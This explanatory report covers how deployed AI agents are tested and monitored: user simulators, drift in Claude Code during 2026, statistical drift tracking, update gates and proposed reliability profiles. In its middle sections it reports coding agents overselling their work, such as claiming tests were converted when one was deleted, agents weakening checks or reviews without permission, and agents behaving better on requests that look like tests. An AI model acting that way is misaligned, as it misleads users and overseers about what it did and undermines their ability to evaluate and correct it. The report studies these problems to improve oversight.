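Many tests use a second language model as the customer, because a fixed list of messages can't adapt to what the agent does. The tester gives this model a goal and some facts, for instance that the customer bought $60 shoes 12 days ago, wants a refund and has lost the order number. The model then exchanges messages with the agent until the request appears settled. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but the score depends on both models. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026)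 kept the agent the same on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulator with 451 people, who played the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

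The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at the start, where a person might just ask for help with a return. When they did, the test couldn't show whether the agent would remember to ask for a missing order number. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulators also complained less when a conversation went badly.

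Simulators can also make an agent look worse. The agent scored below 63.6% with four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate people, probably because those models were bad at following their instructions. One of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions on 18 tasks. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. Chance may explain part of the first gap, since an agent will usually do a little better on a new attempt at tasks chosen because it failed all five runs.

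A tester therefore can't correct every simulated score by subtracting 14 points. The error also depends on who the real customers are. In the same study, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. An average over all users can hide gaps this large.

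Making a simulated user sound more human doesn't necessarily bring the agent's score closer to its results with real people. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) compared several methods in *CUEing User Simulators* and found that the most human-sounding simulators did not always best reproduce the agent's successes and failures with people.

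Checks on user simulators can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in a simulator, such as approving broken work or judging one agent more leniently than the others. Four earlier evaluation methods each caught at most six. All four missed the leniency towards one agent, even though this fault changed the agents' ranking. The team's own method caught all ten, but the team had also chosen the faults.

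The people in the τ-bench studies were playing a part, so they aren't a perfect standard. Someone trying to get back her own $60 may be more persistent or angrier than someone following a script. Still, a sensible compromise is to use simulated users to compare agents on many tasks, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

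### Tests that look like tests

A model may respond differently to a request that looks like a test. Suppose the refund agent checks the customer's identity every time a request comes from "Test Customer" about a $100.00 order, but only 90% of the time otherwise. It would get a perfect score for identity checks on a test made up only of "Test Customer" requests. More runs wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all use the same kind of request. As with speed tests, the operator can also make results misleading by recognising the tester's account and giving it better service.

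Rewording test prompts may not be enough to make them resemble real use. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) used a simple classifier to label prompts as resembling tests or real use, based on a model's internal activity. It labelled 14.8% of a set of test prompts as resembling real use. Rewriting the prompts to seem more natural raised this to 26.4%, while random changes raised it only to 15.1%. These labels don't measure how much a model's behaviour would change, but they suggest that testers can't assume a prompt will pass as real because it looks real to a person.

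The shop could check for this by having one grader score both test conversations and real ones of the same kind. If the agent handles 98% of test returns correctly but only 93% of real ones, the tests are either recognisable as tests or too easy. Either way, the shop shouldn't rely on the 98%.

### Sampling real conversations

Grading a random sample of live traffic avoids most of these problems because the requests are real, their mix matches actual use on average, and there is no test for the agent to recognise. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study of this kind by the AI research lab Transluce. The study covers about 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work. Some sessions came from Transluce's staff and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a collection of sessions that open-source developers had left in public code repositories.

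The study looked for overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversold its work when its report would make a reasonable user think the work was more complete or better tested than the evidence in the session showed. For example, one agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work. Monitor evasion meant weakening a check or review without permission.

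Claude Opus 5 judged every session against a detailed rubric. The researchers refined the rubric by reading flagged sessions, and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each verdict of "severe". A case was severe if the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, such as deploying unreviewed code.

| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
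| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Any monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The headline rate of about 2% therefore applies to the SWE-chat sessions, not to coding agents in general. With the same judge and rubric, severe overselling was far less common at Transluce, where the people, the tasks and perhaps the agents were different. Almost half of the severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules for an agent to break. Treating those sessions as independent makes the result look more precise than it is. Over three-quarters of the SWE-chat sessions judged for overselling used Claude Opus 4.6, so newer agents may behave differently.

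The judge probably missed some cases. Transluce reports that lies of omission were hard to catch, because finding them meant checking the whole session for something the agent hadn't done. The second model reviewed only cases already flagged as severe, so it could remove false alarms but not find missed cases. The researchers also called a case severe only if the transcript alone proved it, and without the full code they often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered.

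### When nobody knows if the agent was right

Testers know the right outcome in advance, but in live use it may become clear only weeks later, or never. Leest and colleagues give the example of card fraud, which a company may discover only when a customer disputes the payment. If the refund agent wrongly turns a customer away, she may complain to her bank a month later, but a customer who gets $20 too much will probably say nothing. If the shop grades only the conversations whose outcome it knows, it will miss many of the overpayments, and its success rate for September may keep changing until November.

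A quicker method is to judge the agent's work by the user's reaction. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* has a judge model read the developer's next message and decide whether they accepted the work or pushed back. This gives a result for almost every request, but a developer who hasn't yet noticed that the agent deleted a test will seem satisfied.

Users can't always tell whether an agent has succeeded. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had succeeded, they said yes for 71% of the conversations that had failed τ-bench's database check. For 33% of the conversations that had passed, they said the agent had been unsuccessful or only partly successful. Errors in τ-bench's answer keys may explain some of this disagreement, but a customer also can't see whether the agent recorded her refund correctly. For a sample of conversations, the shop could wait 60 days, then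 compare the payment processor's records with its policy and look for complaints. This would be slow and take staff time, but it would find overpayments that no customer reports.

Reading real conversations also exposes private information. A dispute about a missing parcel may contain a home address, a bank letter and an explanation of why the customer was in hospital that week. Lv and colleagues had their organisation's permission to use its employees' sessions, but they still replaced names, accounts and file paths, had a person review every task, and afterwards audited all 281 released tasks. They rejected tasks that they couldn't make safe without changing the meaning. If the shop rejected conversations on the same basis, it would probably remove more disputes than routine returns, and the sample would again differ from the real mix.

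The shop could instead let the assessor grade conversations on the shop's own systems and take away only the grades. The sample would still include disputes and customers' messages would stay on those systems, but nobody else could check the assessor's grading.

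## How can anyone tell that a deployed agent has changed?

A success rate measured in September describes only how the agent performed that month. Suppose the refund agent handled 95% of requests correctly in September but only 92% in October, although nobody at the shop had changed it. A customer who gets the wrong refund can't tell whether the agent has become worse or she was unlucky, and neither can the shop until it has enough results to compare. Engineers use the term "drift" for any change in a deployed agent's behavior over time, announced or not.

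### What can change

| What changes | How it might affect the refund agent | Who knows at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider replaces the model behind a general name such as "latest" | The provider, and operators who read its notices |
| Harness | A new instruction to be brief makes the agent skip a question | Whoever maintains the harness, often a supplier |
| Serving | A faulty update on the host's servers garbles some tool calls | Possibly nobody |
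| Tools and data | The courier renames the field that holds the delivery date | The courier |
| Users | January brings a wave of gift returns | Nobody, until someone counts |
| Memory | The agent saves a note about one late refund and treats it as a rule | Nobody, unless someone reads the notes |

Changes by model providers can be large. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of the fall came from formatting marks that the later version added around its code. A harness that stripped the marks would have hidden most of the problem, but without that step it would have suddenly stopped working.

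Faults in how a model is served can degrade an agent even if the model's weights stay the same. In August 2025, a faulty update to the software that runs Anthropic's models made Claude Opus 4.1 worse on some requests for 56.5 hours, as the developer Simon Willison noted at the time. Chishti and colleagues mention another fault from that period, a routing error that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

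The shop can run a fixed set of test requests alongside its grading of real conversations to tell whether the agent has changed or customers are asking for different things. If the pass rate falls in real conversations but not in the tests, the likely cause is a change in what customers ask for, or in some data that the tests don't use. Drift caused by the agent's saved notes about real customers is harder to catch this way, because a new test account starts without them. The tester would have to copy those notes into the test.

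### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In early March 2026, Anthropic began looking into complaints that it had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in late April, the causes were three unrelated changes to the software around the model:

| Change | Live | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
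| Fault that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort on purpose. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, so Anthropic made it the default and told users in a pop-up message. Users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April Anthropic changed it back to high. In this case the tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic had misjudged how much its users would mind.

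Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper. Because of a bug, the code cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated deletions also prevented Anthropic's servers from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

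This fault got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which few tests would include. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. Some people normally work in sessions that have been idle, although Anthropic describes these as a corner case. Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time in them than in new ones.

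Anthropic had instructed Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which the earlier tests had been too narrow to detect, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

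Anthropic says users made it possible to find the causes, particularly those who sent reports through the program's feedback command or posted reproducible examples. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Each change affected different people at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline.

Some users gathered their own evidence. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 saved sessions with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading code before editing it to editing first. This kind of measure is easy to track because a tester can count reads and edits without knowing whether any answer was right. But measures taken from saved sessions can mislead. Laurenzo also reported that Claude was reasoning less,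 and a Claude Code engineer replied that a February update had hidden reasoning from the saved files, which could look like a decline. He also pointed to a separate February change that let the model vary how long it reasoned. The three changes in Anthropic's account can't explain any complaints from before 4 March.

### The model interface was unaffected

Throughout this period, Anthropic's API, through which other companies' software calls its models, worked normally, so a company that sent requests to Opus 4.6 from its own harness saw no change. But a company that had built its agent on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's ready-made harness, was affected along with users of Claude Code, even though the model's name and weights had not changed.

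Any test of the model alone would therefore have missed the problem. The Kimi Vendor Verifier compares model hosts, and a similar check of Anthropic's API in early April would have found nothing wrong. If the shop's refund agent had run on the affected harness, a test could have revealed the problem only by running the complete agent and resuming a conversation after an hour's break.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the instructions, and to keep removing lines one at a time to measure their effect. Changes that might make the agent less capable would get a longer trial period and a gradual release. Anthropic also said it would improve its automated code reviewer. When it gave the reviewer the faulty code again, with enough surrounding code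 for context, the reviewer found the fault using Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6.

These measures would probably have caught the instruction to write less. They are less certain to catch the next fault that appears only in an unusual state, since somebody has to think of testing that state. Users also have to trust that the faults have been repaired. InfoQ mentions a user who found that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

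### MarginLab's daily test

Outsiders can look for drift by running the same test every day. MarginLab began doing this for Claude Code after Anthropic disclosed the serving faults of 2025. According to the news article *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, it runs 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, and pools the results by week and month. It also records tokens, cost, running time and the number of tool calls. MarginLab uses the ordinary Claude Code program rather than its own harness, so its test includes the layer that failed in the spring.

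The article lists how far the pass rate must move before MarginLab calls the change statistically significant. The last column gives the result of the usual formula, 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / n), for an agent that passes 55% of tasks:

| Runs | MarginLab's threshold | Usual formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.8 points | 13.8 points |
| 350 (one week) | 4.8 points | 5.2 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

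The baseline, the pass rate before any change, is itself an estimate, but the formula treats it as exact. In January 2026, MarginLab reported a drop from 58% to 54% over 655 runs. If the 58% is exact, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 655), or 1.9 points, and the drop is about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a change at least that large, in either direction, about 4% of the time. If the 58% came from another 655 runs, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points, and the drop is only about 1.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a change that large about 14% of the time.

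The evidence may be somewhat stronger if MarginLab repeats the same 50 tasks each day, because differences in difficulty between tasks then cancel out, though any conclusion would apply only to those tasks. If these differences account for half of the variation, a four-point drop is again about two standard errors, even when the baseline comes from a sample of the same size.

Anthropic found a fault in Claude Code that month, introduced on 26 January and withdrawn on 28 January, but it is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Four per cent of 655 runs is about 26 lost passes. At 50 runs a day, the fault could have affected about 100 to 150 runs, so to cause all of those losses it would have had to lower the pass rate by 17 to 26 percentage points on those days.

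The tracker was less useful in the spring. On 6 April, StanAngeloff, in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, described a clear decline in the agent's work and noted that MarginLab's status was "Nominal". Reasoning effort was still set to medium that day, and the fault that deleted reasoning was still active. A benchmark task normally runs without an hour's pause, so more runs would not have revealed the fault. The lower effort may have lowered the pass rate on these tasks too little to reach the threshold. But it should also have reduced token use, and a tracker can often detect that long before a change in the pass rate.

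The instruction to write less was in effect for about four days, or 200 runs. If it lowered the pass rate by three points, the tracker had about one chance in eight of detecting the drop, even with an exact baseline. Detection was also harder because Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on the same day as the instruction. MarginLab always tests the latest Claude Code with the best available model, according to quotations from its page in qwesr123's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. Brown's separate tracker, described in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, put the typical pass rate at about 54% with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7, an 11-point gain that would easily hide a three-point loss.

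Brown sells access to many competing models and tells readers not to depend on one, so he has an interest in showing drift. He takes each model's baseline from its first 14 days, which for Opus 4.7 include the four days when the harmful instruction was live. A fault that is present from the start and stays becomes part of the baseline, a weakness that any tracker could share.

More runs would help, but they are expensive. One of the creators of SWE-bench suggested that MarginLab run 300 tasks at least five times a day. That would reduce the daily threshold from 13.8 points to 2.5. MarginLab uses a $200-a-month subscription for its 50 daily runs, but has estimated that they would cost $100–150 at API prices. At that rate, 1,500 runs would cost $3,000–4,500 a day.

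### False alarms from testing every day

A tester who repeats a test at the 5% level every day gets many chances to be wrong. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent daily tests is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

Over Brown's 95 days it would be more than 99%. Brown advises readers not to trust a single bad day, but his main evidence of a recent decline is one day's pass rate of 52%, against a baseline of 65%. If he also runs 50 tasks a day, that gap is 1.9 standard errors, and an unchanged agent would typically have a few days that bad in three months.

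One remedy is to make each test stricter by dividing the 5% threshold by 30. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the month below 5%, but a day's pass rate must then move by 22 points instead of 13.8 to count as a change. An agent could become much worse without any day's pass rate moving that far.

A sequential test handles this better because it adds up the evidence and allows for repeated looks. Khuong (2018), in *Testing SLO-Type Properties with the Confidence Sequence Method*, describes one for checking a service's success rate against a target. After n runs with a successes, the tester calculates:

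(n + 1) × the chance of exactly a successes in n runs if the rate is still at the baseline

If the result is 0.05 or less, the tester concludes that the rate has changed. The factor n + 1 makes the test stricter as the runs accumulate. If the agent hasn't changed, the chance that the result ever falls to 0.05 is at most 5%, so the tester can check the result after every run, for as long as they like. Khuong's program also stops automatically once the answer is clear and reports a range for the success rate.

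With a baseline of 58%, an agent that passed 18 or fewer of its first 50 tasks would trigger an alarm on the first day. January's result of 354 passes in 655 runs wouldn't come close. The chance of exactly that many passes is about 0.0039, and multiplying by 656 gives 2.5. The pass rate over those runs would have had to fall to about 51% to trigger an alarm. A test that allows any number of checks therefore requires a drop of nearly seven points, compared with just under four for a single planned test.

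Bhardwaj's sequential test keeps a running score that failures raise and successes lower. It is slow to react if an agent changes after a long good period, because months of earlier successes offset the new failures. The tester can restart the test at every known update. For unannounced changes, a method called CUSUM works better. It uses the same score but never lets it drop below its starting value, so a long good period doesn't delay detection. CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, so the tester sets the score that triggers an alarm according to how many runs should pass, on average, between false alarms.

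### Re-running a fixed set of tests

An operator has an advantage over an outside tracker because it knows what its agent is supposed to do and can test exactly that. PRISM, Chaitanya and Gundakaram's system at Yellow.ai, re-runs all of its written scenarios every day. It counts a scenario that used to pass and now fails as drift. A language model then looks for the part of the prompt responsible, rewrites it and runs the scenarios again, until all of them pass or it has made ten attempts. The operator reviews the new prompt before it goes live.

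Chaitanya and Gundakaram most often saw agents skip a required tool call, break an explicit rule, do the steps in the wrong order or jump to the end. The refund agent would be jumping to the end if it handed every customer straight to a person. Failures like these are easy to describe in a pass rule, so a fixed set of tests is a good way to catch them.

Because PRISM simulates the tool replies, the daily run can detect a change in the model but not in the tools. If the courier renamed its delivery-date field, the simulated reply would still use the old name, and every scenario would pass.

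Under PRISM's definition, a chance failure also counts as drift. PRISM found no failures in 99% of 735 daily runs (21 for each of 35 agents), so about seven runs had at least one. The 735 runs contained roughly 38,600 tests. If unchanged agents failed one test in 5,000 by chance, they would produce about seven or eight failures. Changes in the agents may have caused some of the failures PRISM found, but the total doesn't show that they caused any.

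The shop can check whether a failed test signals a change by repeating it 20 times on the same day. For a test that normally fails once in 5,000 runs, even one more failure would be strong evidence of a change. Without this step, an automatic repair system may rewrite a prompt that had nothing wrong with it, and each rewrite could cause new failures that the tests don't cover.

### Checking an update before adopting it

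Daily tests find a problem after customers have met it. Some changes can be tested first. Chishti and colleagues propose that the company using a model should decide for itself whether to accept each update, in four steps:

1. Write down what the agent must do, with a threshold for each requirement.
2. Group the tests by what could go wrong, and run each test several times. Record the model's name, the time and the version of the prompt.
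3. Compare the results in each group with its threshold.
4. If any group falls short, hold the update back until someone has changed the prompt, switched to a fallback or otherwise fixed the problem.

For the refund agent, the groups might be ordinary returns, disputes and attempts to redirect a payment. If each group has its own threshold, an improvement on ordinary returns can't offset a new weakness in payments. In one example, Chishti and colleagues require more than 95% of database tests to pass, every structured output to have the right format, and no security test to fail.

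Choosing a threshold is partly a statistical question, which they leave for future work. Suppose the shop requires 48 passes out of 50. A new version with a true success rate of 97% would fail 19% of the time, while one with a true rate of 93% would pass 31% of the time.

Chishti and colleagues tried the method by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 programming prompts and three to five runs of each. Results for database and login code were stable across models, but results for tasks that required structured data varied more, and some models returned empty data or wrapped the data in extra fields. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They suggest a silent change in the infrastructure could be the cause, but with so few runs, ordinary variation is at least as likely, since they had also seen identical prompts pass in one run and fail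 in another.

This kind of check, often called an update gate, works only for changes that the operator can refuse. The shop can keep its harness at a fixed version and ask for a specific model. But it can't refuse a faulty update to the host's servers, so it also needs daily tests.

### Requests whose outcome changes

An update can raise an agent's average success rate and still make it fail on requests it used to handle. Customers notice these failures, which researchers call negative flips. One way to look for them is to run the old and new versions on the same requests and count how many outcomes differ.

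However, an agent's outcomes differ from its own between runs. If an unchanged agent has a 90% chance of success on each request, the chance that exactly one of two runs succeeds is:

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

The outcomes of 18% of requests may differ after an update even if the update had no effect, because an agent can solve a request in one run and fail it in the next. As a control, the old version can be run twice to see how often its outcomes differ. If it always solved the same 90% of requests, the control would show no differences, and every changed outcome would be the result of the update.

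Even with a control, the total can hide a serious problem. Suppose the old refund agent succeeds 90% of the time on each of 1,000 requests, 100 of which concern gifts. The new version succeeds 95% of the time on the other 900 but only 60% of the time on gifts. On average, the tester would see:

| | Old version run twice | Old version, then new |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90%, then 90% | 90%, then 91.5% |
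| Negative flips, all requests | 90 of 1,000 | About 77 of 1,000 |
| Negative flips, gifts only | 9 of 100 | 36 of 100 |

The success rate has risen and there are fewer negative flips than in the control, but gift returns are now four times as likely to fail. The problem is obvious only in the row for gifts, which is a good reason to group tests by type, as Chishti and colleagues recommend. If the shop doesn't know in advance which group to examine, it can run each request ten times on both versions and look for requests that went from nearly always succeeding to often failing.

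### Different people hold different parts of the evidence

In the Claude Code case, Anthropic knew what it had changed but couldn't at first reproduce what users saw, and users didn't know what had changed. Rao and colleagues found that information was similarly divided across the industry, based on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with around 200 outside experts as well as staff from federal agencies. Model developers often don't know how their models are being used unless the companies deploying them share that information. Those companies can't inspect the model, and may have promised their own customers not to share logs. Workshop participants were also unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

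The participants described practical difficulties too. There are no agreed standards for what to measure, and a measure that suits one use may be meaningless in another, so general tools are hard to build. Suppliers release new features faster than their customers can work out how to monitor them. Human reviewers can't keep up when a system spreads quickly, and monitoring competes with new products for money. How often to monitor is still unsettled, and some participants didn't know what to do when a monitor found something odd. Rao and colleagues collected these difficulties from discussions and papers without measuring how common or costly each one is, so the list is better as a guide to what can go wrong than as a ranking.

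Suppliers could make drift much easier to detect by publishing a dated list of their changes, including edits to the harness and its instructions. InfoQ quotes a user who asked Anthropic for roughly this. If the shop knows when a change was made, it can make one comparison of the weeks before and after, instead of checking for a drop every day and having to allow for false alarms. With 50 different test requests a day, two weeks on each side would give it about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 91%.

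## What does a verified score or certificate entitle a buyer to believe?

Vendors usually show buyers a summary, such as a trust score, badge or certificate, and buyers rarely see the runs, traces and error margins behind a test result. Summaries that look alike can rest on very different evidence. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, means that an accredited auditor has examined how a company manages its AI systems. As Hsu and colleagues point out, it does not certify any particular agent, so a company could hold one even if its refund agent paid the wrong customers.

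Hsu and colleagues propose a different document, the Agent Reliability Profile, which covers a single deployment. They designed it for financial firms but think other industries could adapt it. The proposal is a draft for comment from September 2026, sponsored by MLCommons, the industry body behind the MLPerf speed tests. One of its six authors works for Zendesk, which sells AI customer-service agents.

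### A claim within stated limits

In a Profile, the operator claims only that the agent works reliably within its stated scope: its autonomy, domain, actions and controls. The draft calls these the four axes and gives each a standard vocabulary:

- The autonomy tier runs from T0, where the agent only makes suggestions, to T4, where it acts without approval and software blocks anything outside its limits. At T2 a person approves every material action. At T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks a person for help when it is unsure.
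- The operating domain includes the use case, the customers, the data and the country. The agent should notice when a request falls outside it, then stop or hand over.
- The action classes run from reading records (A1) to creating other agents (A12), ordered mostly by how hard an action is to undo.
- For the control envelope, the draft catalogues 55 safeguards, such as spending limits, approval steps and logs.

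The agent's tier depends on how people actually review its work, whatever the settings require. Suppose the shop has staff approve every refund, which should put its agent at T2. If the log shows that they approve each one within two seconds and never change or reject any, Hsu and colleagues would class the agent as T3, because nobody is really reviewing its work. They also suggest testing the reviewers by having the software occasionally propose a wrong refund, block it before any money moves, and record whether the reviewer caught it.

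The operator also sets floors, which are conditions the agent must meet however well it does on average. If the agent fails a safety floor, the operator can't issue a Profile. Incorrect charges and refunds are the most common violation in Princeton's tests, so a shop has good reason to set a floor for them.

Each entry in a Profile includes its source, which may be a measurement, a check of the live settings, a signed document or the word of a named owner. An entry with no evidence is marked as such. Recording this can expose contradictions, for example when the shop's policy allows the agent only to read customer records but the agent's login also lets it change them.

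A Profile expires after a set period, one month in both of the draft's examples. Some changes void it sooner, such as a new domain, a more consequential kind of action, the loss of a critical control, or a change to the model or harness that could affect tested behaviour.

### A Profile for the refund agent

Here is a short version for the shop, with invented figures:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment and owner | Model, harness, tools and refund policy (version 7) as configured on 1 December 2026; head of customer service |
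| Autonomy | T3: issues refunds by itself and hands disputes to a person |
| Domain | Returns of items bought from the shop in the United States, requested by chat in English |
| Permitted actions | Read orders, calculate refunds, write to customers, refund up to $200 to the original card |
| Prohibited actions | Pay any other card or account, change its own permissions, create other agents |
| Controls | The payment software enforces the $200 limit and the original card; a log records every tool call; staff can switch the agent off |
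| Floors | No refund on another customer's order in 3,000 test runs; no refund before an identity check |
| Result | 480 of 500 test requests handled correctly (95% interval: 93.9% to 97.4%) |
| Sources | Payment limits: measured. Log: checked in the live settings. Handovers to staff: attested by the owner |
| Not covered | Gift cards, phone calls, other languages, refunds above $200 |
| Valid until | 31 December 2026, or any change to the model, harness, tools, permissions or policy |

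The result is consistent with the advertised 95% but doesn't confirm it. The evidence for the first floor depends on the number of runs, and even 3,000 clean runs don't rule out a failure rate of up to 0.1%. The $200 limit is better supported, because the payment software enforces it.

The shop could make its Profile easier to earn by narrowing the claim, for example by excluding damaged items. This is honest, but a buyer who skips the "not covered" row will overestimate the agent. Hsu and colleagues leave the choice of controls to the institution and its regulators, so a Profile can show that the $200 limit works even if $200 is not a sensible limit.

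The expiry rules work only if somebody notices a change. The fault that deleted Claude Code's reasoning lasted about two weeks. If a company had built an agent on the same harness and issued a one-month Profile the day before the fault began, the Profile would have appeared valid throughout.

### Asserted, validated and verified

Hsu and colleagues define three levels of assurance. The form of the Profile stays the same, but the evidence behind it gets stronger:

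| Level | What happens | What a buyer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1: asserted | The operator compiles its documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result. Nobody runs the agent. | This is what the operator believes it has deployed. |
| 2: validated | The operator tests the agent in its own environment. | The operator found no critical control failure under the conditions it tested. |
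| 3: verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests in that environment and signs a report. | An outsider found no such failure under those conditions. |

Each axis can have a different level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four:

headline level = min(autonomy, domain, actions, controls)

Suppose an outside assessor has tested the refund agent's actions and controls (Level 3), and the shop has tested the domain itself (Level 2). Nobody has tested the handover of disputes to staff, so autonomy is at Level 1. The headline is then Level 1, even though the average is 2.25. Hsu and colleagues consider the handover to be where the risk lies at T3. A customer's dispute could wait three days because nobody sees it, and testing the payment software would not catch that.

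At Level 3, an outside assessor runs the tests instead of the shop, but the testing tool and its requirements are the same as at Level 2. If the scenarios are too easy, the assessor can miss the same faults the shop did.

A separate flag marks agents that an independent assessor has also tested in a shared environment, using hidden scenarios that change over time. This is the only result in the scheme that supports comparing two companies' agents, because Levels 1 to 3 rely on each company's own environment. The flag doesn't raise the headline level. A shared environment would lack the shop's own orders, help-centre articles and staff, so a good result there is weaker evidence about the shop's deployment.

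Companies that build many agents on one platform would find it impractical to test each from scratch. BNY, a US bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its platform. Hsu and colleagues would give such a platform its own Profile, which would limit what any agent built there can do, and each agent's Profile would refer to the platform's. If one agent exceeded that limit, the platform's Profile and every Profile that relied on it would become void. The platform's Profile covers only containment, so by itself it gives a buyer no evidence that a vendor's agents give the right refunds.

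As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of the Profile. Hsu and colleagues want to check first whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. Institutions would then fill in Level 1 Profiles for real agents and measure the effort, and could stop if the work proved too burdensome or the results didn't help with decisions. It isn't yet known which of the Profile's measures predict real incidents, so there is no evidence that agents with a Level 3 Profile cause fewer losses than agents without one.

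### What a single score can hide

Other services condense everything into one number. AgentTrust, built by the company Assisterr, tests agents and the tool servers they use, and publishes the weights behind its score. Suppose each part runs from 0 to 100 and the refund agent gets these results:

| Part | Weight | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 35% | 96 | 33.6 |
| Safety | 20% | 50 | 10.0 |
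| Reliability | 15% | 90 | 13.5 |
| Process quality | 10% | 90 | 9.0 |
| Latency | 10% | 100 | 10.0 |
| Schema quality (how well the tools are described) | 10% | 100 | 10.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 86.1 |

An agent that scored 86 on every part would get almost the same total. A shop that requires at least 95 for safety would reject both, but it couldn't tell from the total how badly the first one had failed. With these weights, an agent could score 80 overall with a safety score of zero. A vendor can also trade one property for another. If skipping the identity check lowered the refund agent's safety score by 10 points and raised its latency score by 20, its total would stay the same.

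The label on one part of a score can also be misleading. AgentTrust's five kinds of adversarial test cover hidden instructions in the input, leaks of personal data, invented facts, input overflow and attempts to extract the agent's own instructions. None of them checks, for example, whether a refund went to the right customer. AgentTrust also offers a fast lookup, which returns either a stored score or the result of a check that only reads the tool descriptions and calls no tools. A buyer therefore needs to know which kind of check produced the result.

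*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes a standard format for exchanging trust scores. Each score would be a signed and dated number from 0 to 1, but every provider would use its own formula, as credit bureaus do. One provider could give the refund agent 0.9 and another 0.6, and both scores would meet the specification. A credit score is meant to predict whether a borrower will repay, so lenders can check it against what borrowers later did, but Hood's early draft doesn't define a similar outcome for checking an agent's score.

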